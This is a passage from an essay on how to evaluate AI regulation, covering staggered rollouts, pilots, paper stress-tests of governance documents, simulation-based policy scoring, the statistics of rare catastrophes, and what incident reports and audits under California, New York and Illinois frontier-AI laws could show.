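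A legislature can make a rule easier to evaluate by staggering its start. If it randomly chooses which employers must comply a year early, the others show what would have happened without the rule. This could work well for hiring tools, which many employers use, but there are too few frontier developers for the same method to work well. Suppose a law covers six developers and three start early. Even if all three fix a weakness that year and none of the others does, chance alone would produce this split one time in 20. A less complete split would be weaker evidence.

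Governments can also pilot a rule by applying it to a few companies or for a limited time. In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed. Either can show what compliance costs and which requirements confuse companies. When Colorado's legislators postponed their AI law, they could have used the delay to run a pilot and learn about costs.

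Companies that volunteer for a pilot are probably better prepared than the rest, and they may be more careful while a regulator is watching. So a pilot can show that a rule is unworkable more reliably than it can show that a rule works. If willing companies can't comply even with the regulator's help, others probably can't either. But even if five volunteers comply easily, fifty reluctant companies may struggle, for example because there aren't enough good auditors.

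### Testing policies before anyone adopts them

Governments can test their own response without waiting for an incident. The Comptroller's calls to the hotline were a simple such test. A state could also send its agency a mock report about a dangerous AI model and measure how long the report takes to reach someone with the power to act. This would show whether officials can respond, though not whether their response would prevent any harm.

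Other methods test policies on paper. Workshop participants often discuss how a policy would hold up in several imagined futures, but these discussions are hard to repeat or compare. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) instead used fixed scoring rules to test 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios. This made one case for each university and scenario, or 75 in total. In some scenarios AI assisted a person, in others it did a task for someone who set the goal and reviewed the results, and in the rest it acted with little supervision. For each case, Poudyal checked whether the documents gave a named person the authority to decide and set out criteria, a procedure, safeguards and a way to challenge the decision.

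The documents provided a complete route to a decision in only 20 cases: 16 of the 25 where AI assisted a person, 4 of the 25 where it did a delegated task, and none of the 25 where it acted largely alone. In 50 cases the documents named someone responsible but didn't say clearly enough how that person should decide. A university could fix much of this by writing better rules, without learning anything new about AI.

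The scoring was strict, since one missing element left a case unresolved. Poudyal also did all the coding alone and didn't check the results against how the universities handle real cases. Staff may improvise successfully or follow unpublished internal rules.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried to find promising combinations of policies. Members of the public had suggested ways to reduce harm from AI in the media, including 31 for political manipulation, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A language model took short stories about the harm and rewrote them as if a given combination were in force. A model fitted to the public's ratings then judged how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. Each combination received a score:

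*F* = *αM* − *βC* + *γD*

*M* is the perceived reduction in harm, *C* is the researchers' estimate of the cost, and *D* is how strongly the public supports the measures. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* reflect the policymaker's priorities. A search program kept the best combinations of measures and varied them to look for better ones. With equal weights, it chose a few cheap and popular measures. When harm reduction had the largest weight, it chose many more.

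Barnett and colleagues stress that *M* measures perceived, not actual, harm reduction, and they didn't compare it with the results of a real policy. How well a policy works in the rewritten story depends on the language model that rewrites it. If the model's story wrongly shows readers paying attention to labels on AI-written news, labels will get a high score. The method can therefore help a legislator find options worth considering, but it can't establish what they would achieve.

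Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score the text of proposals on how much they emphasise safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. They used expert judgement to design the scoring, and found that their tool picks up differences between proposals that commercial language models blur. They didn't check the scores against real outcomes, because the tool isn't meant to measure whether a policy works. New York City's hiring law would presumably score high on civil rights whether or not it has helped job applicants. The scores could still help legislators compare hundreds of bills and see where they disagree about priorities.

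### Fast technology and rare disasters

One objection to relying on policy studies is that AI changes faster than researchers can report. New York City passed its hiring law in late 2021, and the Comptroller's audit came out four years later. The law's effect on discrimination is still unknown. A study of frontier models that took as long would describe rules for systems that few people still used.

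Researchers also cannot randomly expose some countries to a catastrophe to see whether a rule would have prevented it. A good record is weak evidence of safety, as the *Challenger* disaster showed. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 95% with the rule and 90% without it, so ten such years are almost no evidence that the rule works.

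But researchers can measure intermediate outcomes much sooner. In the first example of a testing rule, the legislator should vote yes if testers catch more than a third of dangerous abilities. To estimate that rate, a government could hide a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability in a model and ask auditors to find it. If they succeeded in 20 of 40 independent trials, the true rate would probably be between 34% and 66%, and even the low end would just justify a yes vote. Testing safeguards can provide similar evidence about rules that require them.

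Intermediate outcomes are useful only if they are closely linked to harm. The number of posted audits in New York City was an intermediate outcome too, and researchers could learn almost nothing about discrimination from it. A planted ability may be easier to find than a real one. A developer may ignore what the auditors find, so evaluators would also need to track whether auditors report the problem and whether the developer fixes it before release.

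Evidence from other industries can fill some of the gaps, especially about how organisations behave. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found false data from both regulated companies and outside auditors. AI developers and their auditors may face similar temptations, so legislators already have a reason to have a sample of AI audits rechecked. Estimates of how much harm a rule prevents are harder to transfer, because they depend on the technology and on how people misuse it.

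These replies answer the first half of the objection better than the second. Better auditing probably lowers the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody can measure by how much, so legislators will have to rely partly on judgement.

Public institutions can at least make their AI rules easier to revise. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that they review the rules every three or six months and make if-then commitments to tighten controls. This would shorten the delay between learning something and acting on it. Xavier hasn't tested the proposal, though, and frequent reviews achieve little without new evidence.

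### What the new state laws could reveal

California's law on frontier models has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Researchers will learn more from the first incident reports about how companies respond to problems than about whether the laws reduce them, because there are no comparable reports from earlier years. The reports could show how long a company took to notice an incident, whether its published safety framework covered that kind of failure, and whether the same failure happened again. Researchers will need these details as well as the number of incidents.

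From 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If researchers can see both reports, they could check how much was wrong or missing in the New York report. That evidence would help legislators choose deadlines, which they have so far set without it.

The Illinois audits start in 2028 and could provide a regular outside check on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. If auditors find that companies often skip tests they have promised to run, publishing a framework isn't enough to make them follow it. Researchers will need at least two rounds of audits to see whether companies improve, so they can't expect an answer before 2029. Comparisons between states won't help much, because the same few developers operate in all of them and are unlikely to build a separate model for each.

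How much anyone learns will also depend on how the states keep the reports. In New York City, employers often replaced an old bias audit with the new one at the same web address, and Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. They recommend a public collection of all audits in a standard format, with old versions preserved. Illinois could set one up before its audits begin, and researchers could record how developers test their models now so that they have a baseline for the first audits.
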